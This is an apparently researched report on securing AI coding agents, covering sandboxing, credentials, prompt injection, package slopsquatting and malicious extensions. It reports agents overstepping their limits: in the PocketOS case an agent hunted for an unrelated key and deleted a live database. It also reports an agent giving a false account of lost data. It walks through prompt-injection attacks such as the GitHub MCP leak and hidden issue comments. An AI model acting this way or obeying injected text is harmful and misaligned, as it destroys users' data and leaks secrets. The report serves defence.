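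Many sandboxes share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine, so a kernel flaw could let a command escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and NVIDIA recommends one for agents that run arbitrary code for this reason. It also recommends destroying the environment after each task or at regular intervals, because old sandboxes accumulate credentials and code from earlier projects. In the billing company's imagined incident, a fresh machine would not have contained the old configuration file whose key caused the damage.

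But isolation makes monitoring harder. Companies that tested Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and Anthropic could offer them only logs to read afterwards. A disposable machine also cannot protect other systems for which the agent has a valid key.

The remaining control is to limit the agent's credentials. NVIDIA advises starting the sandbox with none, then adding only those the task needs, preferably through a broker that issues short-lived tokens. The cloud version of Claude Code keeps its GitHub credential in a proxy. Anthropic described this arrangement in October 2025, ten months before Britain's NCSC suggested it. The proxy also checks that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch.

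A token's permissions usually matter more than its lifetime, because a short lifetime does not prevent damage during the task itself. An agent holding an hour-long token with permission to delete the live database can delete the database at any time in that hour.

### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS case shows what can happen when a powerful key is left where an agent can find it. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, slightly earlier than IT Brew's report. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, an AI code editor. It was working on staging, a test copy of the live system, when a credential did not match.

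The agent decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that key to manage web domains and did not know it could do anything else. The agent deleted the live database and the backups in the same volume with one request that took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies that use PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane first had to use a three-month-old backup. Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* confirms that Railway later recovered the data. IT Brew's account of a deleted database is correct but omits the recovery.

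Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the company's website did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, but Abdelwahab does not say that they restrict particular actions. A token for the live project might therefore have been able to delete its database even if Crane had wanted the token only for domains.

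Crane also put great weight on the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, rejected this as evidence. A model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation from the text in its context, which may not be what caused its earlier action, so logs are a much better guide to what happened. Replit's agent had been just as fluent when it wrongly said the data was gone.

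The behaviour before the deletion has occurred in more than one product. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent got an authentication error and began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode now has a rule against this, but a team can also keep other keys off the machine so that the agent can't find them there.

A sandbox that hid files outside the project would have helped PocketOS only if the token was stored there. A network allow list would probably have failed, because the staging system was also hosted on Railway and the agent may have needed to contact it. Running the agent on a disposable machine with only a staging credential would have been the best protection available to PocketOS.

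Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through its API, so that users can undo them. Its website already had this delay, but the API used to delete volumes immediately. The delay protects customers even if their agent has a key it should not have and nobody is watching.

### Which commands count as high-impact

The Five Eyes guide was not written for coding agents, but its advice fits the Replit and PocketOS cases fairly well. The isolation it recommends would have kept both agents away from live data. Its advice that a person should approve the deletion of critical records might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and a person reviewing the same request, which identified the volume by a string of characters, might have made the same guess.

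The guide leaves developers to decide what "critical" means on their own systems. Test programs routinely create and delete databases, and the command for deleting a live database can be identical, so no list of commands can distinguish the two cases. A developer has to know which databases hold real data and give the agent access only to the others.

Anthropic's default rules for auto mode are more specific about software work. They block more than twenty kinds of action, including overwriting a repository's history, turning off logging, searching for usable credentials, pushing directly to the main branch and deploying to a live system. They permit some similar-looking actions, such as installing packages the project already lists. A team could use these rules as a first draft of its own list, but it would have to add local details that Anthropic cannot supply. By default, the classifier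 treats only the repository in which the agent is working as trusted, so the team's company has to specify which other servers and storage it owns.

Railway's change shows that a team can sometimes lower an action's risk under the Five Eyes scheme by making the action reversible. Before an overnight run, the billing company could turn on delayed deletion and test a backup that the agent cannot reach. It could then recover a deleted volume with little disruption. A leak of customer files cannot be reversed, so outgoing traffic should have the strictest limit.

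The developer also has to decide what happens when the agent reaches a limit overnight. In a scripted run, Claude Code ends the process after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, because there is no one to ask. The billing company might find the repair unfinished in the morning. If that happens often, the developer will be tempted to loosen the rules. Adding the one package source or test credential the task was missing is safer than allowing a whole class of commands.

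## Agents that read untrusted repository content

A coding agent has to read text written by strangers to do its job. In the overnight run, this includes the customer's email pasted below the bug report. If the email contains instructions, the agent may follow them using every permission its operator granted for the repair. BSI and ANSSI described this attack in 2024, but they were considering an assistant whose user still had to run its output.

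### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Security engineers have solved a similar problem before. SQL is the language that programs use to query databases, and for years attackers typed SQL commands into web forms and got databases to run them. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

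In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's NCSC in December 2025, technical director David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the rule that makes a database keep data separate from instructions. A model receives everything as one sequence and predicts what comes next, even if parts of that sequence are labelled or ranked. Training a model to put its operator's instructions first makes it more likely to do so, but doesn't guarantee it as a database's rule would. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

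Teaching the model to refuse isn't enough to stop prompt injection. *PIPETTE* (2026) contrasts injection with a jailbreak, in which the user makes a harmful request and the model only has to refuse it. In an injection, the user's request is legitimate and the hostile text sits among data the agent needs, so the agent must ignore the hostile text and still use the data. For example, a customer's email may contain both an injected instruction and the only example of a date that the billing program rejects.

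Separating instructions from data is even harder in software work because legitimate bug reports often contain instructions, such as a command to run to reproduce the fault or a suggestion about which function to change. A good agent follows some of these, so it has to judge both where an instruction came from and whether following it serves the user.

### Where strangers' text gets in

| Place | Who can write there | Why an agent reads it |
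|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments | Anyone with a GitHub account, if the repository is public | To sort, answer or fix the issue |
| Pull requests | Any contributor | To review the change |
| READMEs and documentation | The maintainers of that project | To learn how to use the software |
| Rule files such as AGENTS.md | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they merge | The harness loads them as instructions |
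| Source code of dependencies | The package's authors | To trace an error |
| Web pages | Anyone | To look up an error message |

A private repository closes some of these routes, but the pasted email shows how a stranger's words can still get in.

The text may also be invisible to people. GitHub never displays HTML comments, which are notes between special markers in a page's raw text, but most agents receive the raw text. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for such hidden text. They filtered out routine machine markers, classified the rest with two models and checked the remaining items by hand. They found 2,281 hidden messages aimed at AI agents.

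Only 43 of these messages were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items. Two thirds of the messages came from projects coordinating their own agents. Others specified the tone a team's AI reviewer should use, or kept agents away from parts of a pull request meant for people.

The attacks were rare, and more than half targeted a project's own agents for sorting issues, reviewing code or running automated jobs. One in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attackers had studied the project's setup. In July 2026, someone opened a bug report in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The report looked ordinary but contained hidden instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step might expose it.

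Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. A project might well choose such a model to sort issues, since the work is simple and plentiful. The search covered only hidden text, so 43 is a minimum. Attackers don't need to hide their text if they expect nobody to read an issue before the agent does.

### Three conditions for a leak

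An agent can leak private data to an attacker only if it can access that data, reads attacker-controlled text that could redirect it, and can send data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" (Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*).

The three conditions are useful to operators because removing any one is enough. They are easy to overlook because each is normal in software work. For example, the overnight agent can read the company's private code, reads the customer's email, and can push a branch and download packages.

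The account covers data theft but not every kind of harm. An attacker can use injected instructions to make an agent delete a database or add a backdoor to the code if the agent reads them and is able to carry them out. An operator who removes the private data still has to limit what the agent can change.

### The GitHub MCP disclosure

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May 2025 by the Zurich security company Invariant Labs, documents a leak in which every component worked as designed. The company's researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories. They then connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to the account through GitHub's official MCP server.

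The researchers, playing the attacker, first opened an issue on the public repository, which anyone can do on GitHub. The issue looked like a suggestion for improving the project, but it contained a request for information from the owner's other repositories.

Acting as the owner, they then asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent fetched the list through the MCP server, which added the planted text to its prompt along with the rest of the list. It then read the private repositories, which the owner's credentials allowed it to access.

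Finally, the agent put what it had found in a new pull request in the public repository. The pull request named a private project and revealed the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. Anyone could read it, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive the data.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" instead. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that the problem had no obvious fix. GitHub could not patch it on the server because the server had only carried out authorised requests.

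A network allow list would not have stopped the leak either, because the data left through GitHub itself. Credentials limited to the public repository would have prevented it, because the agent could not have read any private data.

The researchers demonstrated this attack on their own account, and Invariant Labs sells tools to prevent such leaks. But the company published the full record of the agent's actions, and the attack requires no special access.

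### Measured success rates

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, shows how much a test result depends on the attacker. CAISI tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking environments from ETH Zurich. Each agent received a legitimate task and came across data containing an attack. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

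CAISI and the British AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The model is now two years old and wasn't doing software work, so neither this success rate nor the earlier one describes a current coding agent. The increase is still a reason to be cautious about any low score based on attacks the model's developer already knew.

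A later competition did include coding agents. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers, and CAISI helped with the analysis. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, and broke every model at least once. (An earlier contest, the subject of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, collected 1.8 million attacks.)

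Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding. The organisers copied real open-source repositories and used transcripts from real coding tools. Participants could write text in places an attacker could plausibly control, such as code comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions. In one type of attack, they tried to make an agent insert a backdoor instead of fixing a bug. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message.

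Attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.51% of attempts, compared with 4.82% for agents using other tools and 3.13% for agents operating a screen. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic coding transcripts may have resembled the models' safety training. Overall attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much, so these rates are too high in that respect. They are also lowered by counting every failed experiment and leaving out harmful actions that the agent failed to conceal. About 16% of attempts made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action, and only about half of those also passed the concealment test. Concealment matters less in an unattended overnight run because nobody reads the final message until morning.

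The organisers also reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks transferred much less well from weak models to strong ones. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on the model that is hardest to attack and expect them to be useful against many others.

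Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's own figures from a Gray Swan test, in which the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and it may not carry over to agents that read code repositories.

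Results appear worse in tests of complete coding agents. In August 2026, *Beyond the Payload* reported how often injections planted in a repository's files succeeded while agents did routine jobs.

| Agent and model | Preparing the project, with a poisoned configuration file | Running the tests, with a poisoned test file |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 51.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
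| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 12.5% |

Each percentage seems to come from only about 40 runs, so small differences mean little. But the gap between Codex and OpenCode in the right-hand column is large, even though both used GPT-5.4. The harness evidently has a large effect on safety, so a buyer needs to know more than a model's score in a competition. The agents also rarely raised an alert when running the tests. Codex did so in 10.3% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 2.5% with GPT-5.5.

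### What a 1% success rate adds up to

An agent that works every night reads a lot of text, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose each hostile item has a 1% chance of success, the rate Anthropic has reported from tests against an adaptive attacker, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

The chance that one item fails is 0.99. If the items are independent, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.13. The chance of at least one success is therefore

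1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

The chance passes 50% at the 69th item. If better training cuts the success rate for each item to 0.1%, the chance across 200 items falls to about 18%.

Attacks are rarely independent, since the failure of one usually provides some evidence about whether the next will succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results for repeated attempts that differ from what independence would predict.

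| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Some attacks work on a given model almost every time and others almost never, so repeating an attack that usually fails gains little. If the outcome depended only on the text, 200 copies would be no more dangerous than one. CAISI saw the same pattern in 2025, when making 25 tries at each of five malicious tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Independent tries would have raised it close to 100%.

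The assumption can also make the risk look too small. Attackers learn from their failures, so later items may have much more than a 1% chance of succeeding. Companies that use the same model share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one company's agent will probably work on many others. Many breaches could then happen at once.

The calculation also assumes that all 200 items are hostile. At the rate Nakibly and Babo found, an agent reading 200 random items on GitHub would have roughly a 1 in 16,500 chance of encountering any hidden attack. A small private project may never receive one, but a popular public project can't rely on that average because attackers choose their targets.

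### The Five Eyes advice on hostile text

NCSC-NZ and its partners acknowledge in their guide that outside data, such as web search results, can carry injected instructions. They advise builders to structure the prompt with a clear instruction hierarchy, filter inputs, and have agents consider how much to trust each source.

An instruction hierarchy sets whose instructions the model should put first. It helps against clumsy attacks, but the model still has to recognise the rank of each piece of text. The most widely successful template in Gray Swan's competition presented the attacker's text as the control panel of a simulated environment. It worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Rule files add another problem, because a stranger who gets a change to AGENTS.md merged can give their instructions a higher rank without fooling the model. In earlier research cited by Nakibly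 and Babo, attacks using poisoned rule files took over AI code editors with success rates of up to 84%.

Filters are also only a partial defence, as the agencies say of input controls in general. David C warns against blocking known phrases because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. Filters also flag harmless text, particularly on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of posts for 3,721 suspicious phrases, checked the 123 remaining candidates by hand, and found that 116 were false alarms. Many were ordinary English, and 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks. A company that used such a filter might stop its agent from reading reports of the security problems it most needs to fix.

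Removing hidden text works much better because it doesn't require guessing what the text means. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks with HTML comments stripped out, none succeeded. Stripping does cause problems for projects that use hidden markers to coordinate their own agents. Those projects should probably move the markers anyway, since anyone who can comment can forge one, and in ten projects the markers record approvals or bypassed checks. Stripping also doesn't stop visible instructions, such as those in a pasted email.

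The advice on trust is sensible in principle, but it leaves the model to decide what to trust, and the model is what the attacker is trying to fool. Low trust also conflicts with the agent's task, because an agent that distrusted every bug report from a stranger would fix very few bugs.

These three measures therefore aren't enough for an agent whose job is to read strangers' text. The agencies' other advice helps more, especially least privilege and human approval for outgoing traffic. They also suggest dividing work between clearly separated agents with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". This may be their most useful idea for the problem, but it is one item in a list about third-party components, and they don't explain how to do it. NIST was no more specific in January 2026, when its request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentioned instruction hierarchies and agent design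 patterns together, as new approaches that organisations had begun to use.

### Defences in the design and their costs

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist injection will not be enough, and call for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions. David C similarly wants fixed safeguards outside the model. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which an agent that reads someone's text keeps only the privileges that person has.

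The rule would have stopped the GitHub MCP leak. After reading a stranger's issue, the agent could have done only what a stranger can do, which doesn't include opening private repositories. But the billing company's customer has no rights in the company's repository, so the overnight agent could not even edit the code after reading the customer's email. According to The Record, the proposal's author admitted that the rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

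Invariant Labs proposes a milder rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Software outside the model compares each request with earlier ones and blocks any that name a different repository. The rule works well for a date-format fix but would hinder a change that affects both a shared library and the programs that use it. It also doesn't protect secrets stored in the permitted repository.

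Information flow control is more flexible. The software labels data by where it came from and who may see it, and the labels follow the data through the agent's work. The software can then block private data from being sent to a public place, regardless of the model's output. PYMNTS describes Microsoft's FIDES as a system of this kind. Almost everything a coding agent writes depends partly on something a stranger wrote, so if the rules are strict, an overnight run will keep stopping for approval.

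The overnight run would work better with one model to read the issue and comments and a second agent to repair the code. The first model has no tools and no access to secrets. It fills in a short form with fields for the rejected date, the expected result and the program version, and ordinary software checks that each field has the right format. The second agent receives only the form, so it never sees the customer's email.

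The form has to be strict, because the reader may copy the attacker's instructions into a free-text summary. A strict form works for a rejected date but would lose the details of a complicated fault, such as a long error log. The second agent may also come across untrusted text later, when it reads a package's documentation or searches the web. The company would have to send that text through the reader too, or do without it.

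For a routine repair, the company could instead have the developer read the issue before going home and write the task in their own words. This takes a few minutes and keeps the email out of the run, as long as the agent cannot fetch the original issue. It is less practical for a public project that receives hundreds of issues a week, but such a project could let an agent sort the issues with permission only to add labels. A successful attack could then mislabel an issue but not steal a key. David C advises that systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for language models.

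## Agents that install packages, extensions and tools

The overnight agent can install its date-handling package with one command in a few seconds. That installation can run a stranger's code on the agent's machine hours before the developer looks at the pull request.

### What happens during an installation

The agent first chooses a package name, either from memory or from something it has read. It passes the name to a package manager, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript. The package manager looks the name up in a registry, a public site where almost anyone can upload packages. Python's main registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is also called npm. The package manager then downloads the package, usually in the newest suitable version, along with any other packages it needs.

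Many packages include an installation script, which the package manager runs automatically. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling code for the user's processor, but an attacker can put any code in one, and it runs with the agent's access. Malicious code elsewhere in the package runs later, when the agent's tests load it. Deleting the package afterwards does not secure any keys that the code has already stolen.

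*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) points out that this weakness is older than AI. No mainstream package manager checks that a package is authentic, correctly named and free of known flaws before running its code. Bagmar and Saraf think the weakness has been survivable partly because a developer pauses before pressing Enter and may notice a misspelled name, but an agent installs packages without that pause.

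New packages are fairly rare in agents' finished work. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by agents and found that 1.3% added a dependency. That count excludes packages an agent tried and then removed. An agent on a fresh virtual machine also has to install the project's existing packages before it can run the tests, and an attacker may have tampered with one of them.

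### Invented package names

Attackers can register package names that models invent, as BSI and ANSSI warned in 2024. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

The experiment by Spracklen and colleagues that the two agencies cited is still the main study. Overall, the models in it invented 19.7% of the packages they named, but the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names.

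Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five newer models the same programming questions in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The best model from 2024 had a rate of 3.59%, so the leading commercial models have barely improved, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the test, now performs about as well as they do.

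Churilov's first results were about a quarter higher. He had counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that uses it. He based his method on the older study, so the 2024 rates may include some of the same errors.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies at once, although the registries' rules block some of the names.

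Few people seem to be registering invented names so far. Of the 2,282 names Churilov checked, 25 had an owner about six months later, and one of those had carried malware. Some of the other owners may be researchers trying to stop attackers from registering the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

### Agents that can check the registry

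The models in Churilov's study answered from memory, but an agent can look up a package before installing it. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages* reports that live checks in tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor reduce the number of invented packages but do not eliminate them.

A more basic weakness of a lookup is that it can't catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 prompts to models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the packages their detector flagged as suspicious existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. An agent that checked only whether a package existed would have installed them.

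Bagmar and Saraf tested complete agents in July 2026. They hid traps in the setup instructions of small Python projects and asked nine combinations of agent and model to install what each project needed. For four of these combinations, the table gives the number of runs in which the agent avoided or flagged the trap before installing anything.

| Trap | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Cursor, automatic model choice |
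|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Plausible variant of a real name | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Untrusted package source on the same machine | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Untrusted package source on the public web | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Version with a known flaw | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

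The agents were much better at spotting a bad package name than a bad package source. Companies often add private package sources for legitimate reasons, so an attacker's source probably looks routine.

The harness mattered as well as the model, but neither Copilot nor Claude Code was safer in every case. In a larger rerun, Opus 4.8 caught the source on the same machine in only 9 of 30 attempts under Copilot. It did better under Claude Code, which Bagmar and Saraf attribute to that product's pause before running a command. With the smaller Sonnet 4.6, however, Copilot caught the source on the public web every time and Claude Code never did.

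Agents installed a wrongly named package in 91 runs. In 68 of those runs, they warned about the problem only after installing the package, when an attacker's installation script would already have run. A late warning is more useful when a package version has a known flaw, because the flaw usually does no harm until someone exploits it. Opus 4.8 gave this kind of late warning in 28 of its 30 runs in Claude Code.

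Agents also choose vulnerable package versions in real projects. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) covers 117,062 dependency changes and reports that agents selected a version with a known vulnerability 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for people. The gap is small and could partly reflect the kinds of projects that use agents, but a patched version was available in 87% of the cases where agents chose a vulnerable one.

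Telling the agent to be careful helps only with the danger the instruction names. Prompts about names and sources did not help the agent avoid flawed versions. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions, it refused a flawed one in all ten runs, up from two. Ordinary software that checks the name, source and version before any code runs gave broader protection and closed most of the gap.

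### Extensions, MCP servers and skills

The agent is itself installed software, and developers add more software to it. An editor extension, for example, can usually read the same files and keys that the developer can.

Cursor and Windsurf are AI editors built on the open-source code of Microsoft's VS Code, but Microsoft's terms bar them from its extension store. The security company Koi found that such editors had inherited VS Code's list of recommended extensions, some of which did not exist in Open VSX, the public store they used instead. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* explains that anyone could have claimed a missing name, and the editors would then have recommended that person's extension. Koi uploaded a harmless placeholder under one of the names. The risk resembles slopsquatting, except that the wrong name came from a settings file rather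 than a model.

Checking that an extension looks popular is poor protection. In 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for the Solidity programming language in Cursor, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. The fake ranked fourth in the store's search results, above the real extension in eighth place, apparently because the fake had been updated more recently. After the store removed it, another fake appeared with what looked like two million downloads.

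A counterfeit of Claude Code on npm was even harder to recognise, because it contained the whole genuine program plus three files that stole prompts and login details. Its page also linked to Anthropic's real code repository, which was possible because npm does not verify such links. The security company Safety identified the counterfeit on 27 October 2025, and MyBroadband's *Claude Code trojan found in NPM* (2025) reports only 435 downloads.

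An MCP server can become unsafe after passing a careful review, because its owner can later change what a tool does or the description of it that the server gives the agent. OWASP therefore recommends saving a copy of the approved definitions and comparing it with what the server currently sends. It also advises watching for a server that gives its tool the same name as a trusted tool to intercept calls.

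Skills, or instruction packs, can be dangerous without containing any malicious code. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) describes an attack in which an innocent-looking skill makes a coding agent more likely to install a package whose name it made up. A malware scanner would detect little in such a skill.

Agents can also fetch the wrong skill or repository by guessing its address. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked coding tools to copy a repository by name without saying who owned it. The tools fetched a repository the researchers controlled in 7 to 20 of 20 attempts, depending on the tool. General-purpose agents such as OpenClaw fetched the wrong skill at least eight times out of ten. The researchers mostly tested recent projects, whose owners a model is less likely to name correctly, so the rates should be lower for established ones. Developers can prevent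 this by giving the agent the full address.

### Amazon Q and Nx

In July 2025 an attacker added a prompt to the public source code of Amazon Q's extension for VS Code, and Amazon released the altered code to users in version 1.84.0. The prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error had stopped the prompt from running, and replaced the version. Checking the publisher would not have protected users, because the extension did come from Amazon.

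The following month, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm. The versions were available for about five hours. An installation script searched each machine for keys and cryptocurrency wallets and posted what it found to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. Where the script found Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line tools, it started them with their permission checks off and told them to look for valuable files. Developers who were careful about what their agents read could still have had those agents used against them, because the attack began with an ordinary package.

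### The Cursor marketplace

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a maliciously altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor said the altered copy affected up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

Phorion, a security company that specialises in Apple computers, discovered the tampering. Its chief executive, Calum Hall, said in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) that the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension's file, before the user did anything with it. The code tried to give the attacker a lasting way to log in to the machine. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys, which would have shown which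 machines were worth returning to.

The login failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights that the extension did not have. The code still installed programs that run at startup, so uninstalling the extension might not remove everything. According to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), Cursor told affected developers to disconnect and clean their machines, then replace every credential stored on them.

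Early reports, including Help Net Security's, named Open VSX as the source. menow.fr's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor* explains that Phorion corrected this on 31 October and added a second malicious version, 2.1.312, to the one it had first found. Microsoft also analysed the code and said Anthropic had confirmed that its own systems were not breached. Even thorough vetting of Anthropic would therefore not have revealed this risk, which came from the store.

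### Trusted registries and approved versions

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a trusted registry of third-party components, a regularly checked allow list of tools and versions, and software bills of materials when an organisation buys an agent. The agencies wrote these recommendations for the agent's own components, so a software team has to adapt them to the packages an agent picks during a task.

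For packages, the trusted registry becomes the company's internal package source, and a network rule blocks all others. An install then fails if it uses an invented package name or an attacker's package source. However, the overnight agent cannot get its date package if nobody has approved one, so it would have to write the date code itself or leave a request for the morning.

The approved list has to give exact version numbers for the agent's own tools, and automatic updates have to be off. A team that had pinned its Claude Code extension to an earlier version would not have received the altered copies on 29 October, whereas a list that approved "Claude Code" by name would have allowed them.

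A bill of materials is less useful here because it lists only what is in a finished product. It omits packages that an agent installed and then removed, and extensions on a developer's laptop. After the Cursor incident, menow.fr recommended that companies check their deployment history, since an update might already have replaced the malicious version. A team that runs agents overnight needs a similar record of every installation.

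### Installation scripts, waiting periods and lock files

The Five Eyes recommendations on third-party components do not mention three controls that matter greatly when an agent does the installing.

The first safeguard is to block installation scripts. Npm has a setting that skips them, and pip can refuse packages that have to run code during installation. Some legitimate packages will then fail, so the team needs a short list of exceptions. Blocking scripts would have stopped the malicious versions of Nx, but it would not stop a package whose malicious code runs when the tests load it, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

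A waiting period keeps out very recently published releases. OWASP suggests blocking packages below a minimum age and being suspicious of those less than 30 days old. The rule should measure the age of the release rather than of the package, because the malicious Nx release was a new version of a well-established package. A one-day wait would have kept out both the Nx and Cursor releases. The Five Eyes agencies ask that components be "up to date", which is slightly at odds with waiting.

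Waiting works only if someone else discovers the problem in the meantime. The counterfeit Claude Code package first appeared in August 2025, about two months before Safety reported it. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the consultancy Thoughtworks recommends a faster route for urgent patches that the team has verified.

A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a digital fingerprint of the package's contents. If the agent installs strictly from this file, a fresh virtual machine gets the same code as the day before, even if an attacker has since published a newer version. The lock file doesn't protect against a bad new package, because the agent writes that entry itself. OWASP recommends an automatic warning when an agent's pull request changes the lock file, since reviewers tend to skip that file. However, the package has already run by the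 time the warning appears.

The billing company could therefore let the agent install anything already in the lock file without asking, and automatically check the name, source, version and release date of every new package. If the date package failed the check, the agent would have to finish without it or wait for the developer.

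## Agents that open pull requests and work in build pipelines

The overnight agent has now repaired the date function, and the tests pass. Its work exists only on its own virtual machine, where it can't affect the billing program. The agent hands over the repair by pushing a branch to the company's repository and opening a pull request. That can start the build pipeline, which often holds much more powerful credentials than the agent.

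### Whose name is on the change

Every commit names an author, and the repository host checks the credential behind every push. Coding agents differ in whose name and credential they use. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent commits as Copilot and lists the developer who assigned the issue as co-author. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the AI company's GitHub app pushes branches and opens pull requests with the developer's access token, so the work appears under the developer's name.

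Copilot's arrangement lets an investigator tell the agent's changes from the developer's, which is one aim of the NCCoE's concept paper on agent identity. But a separate identity can weaken approval rules. Many teams require someone other than the author to approve a pull request. If the agent is the author, the developer who assigned the task can meet that requirement, so one person could request a change and approve it without a colleague seeing it.

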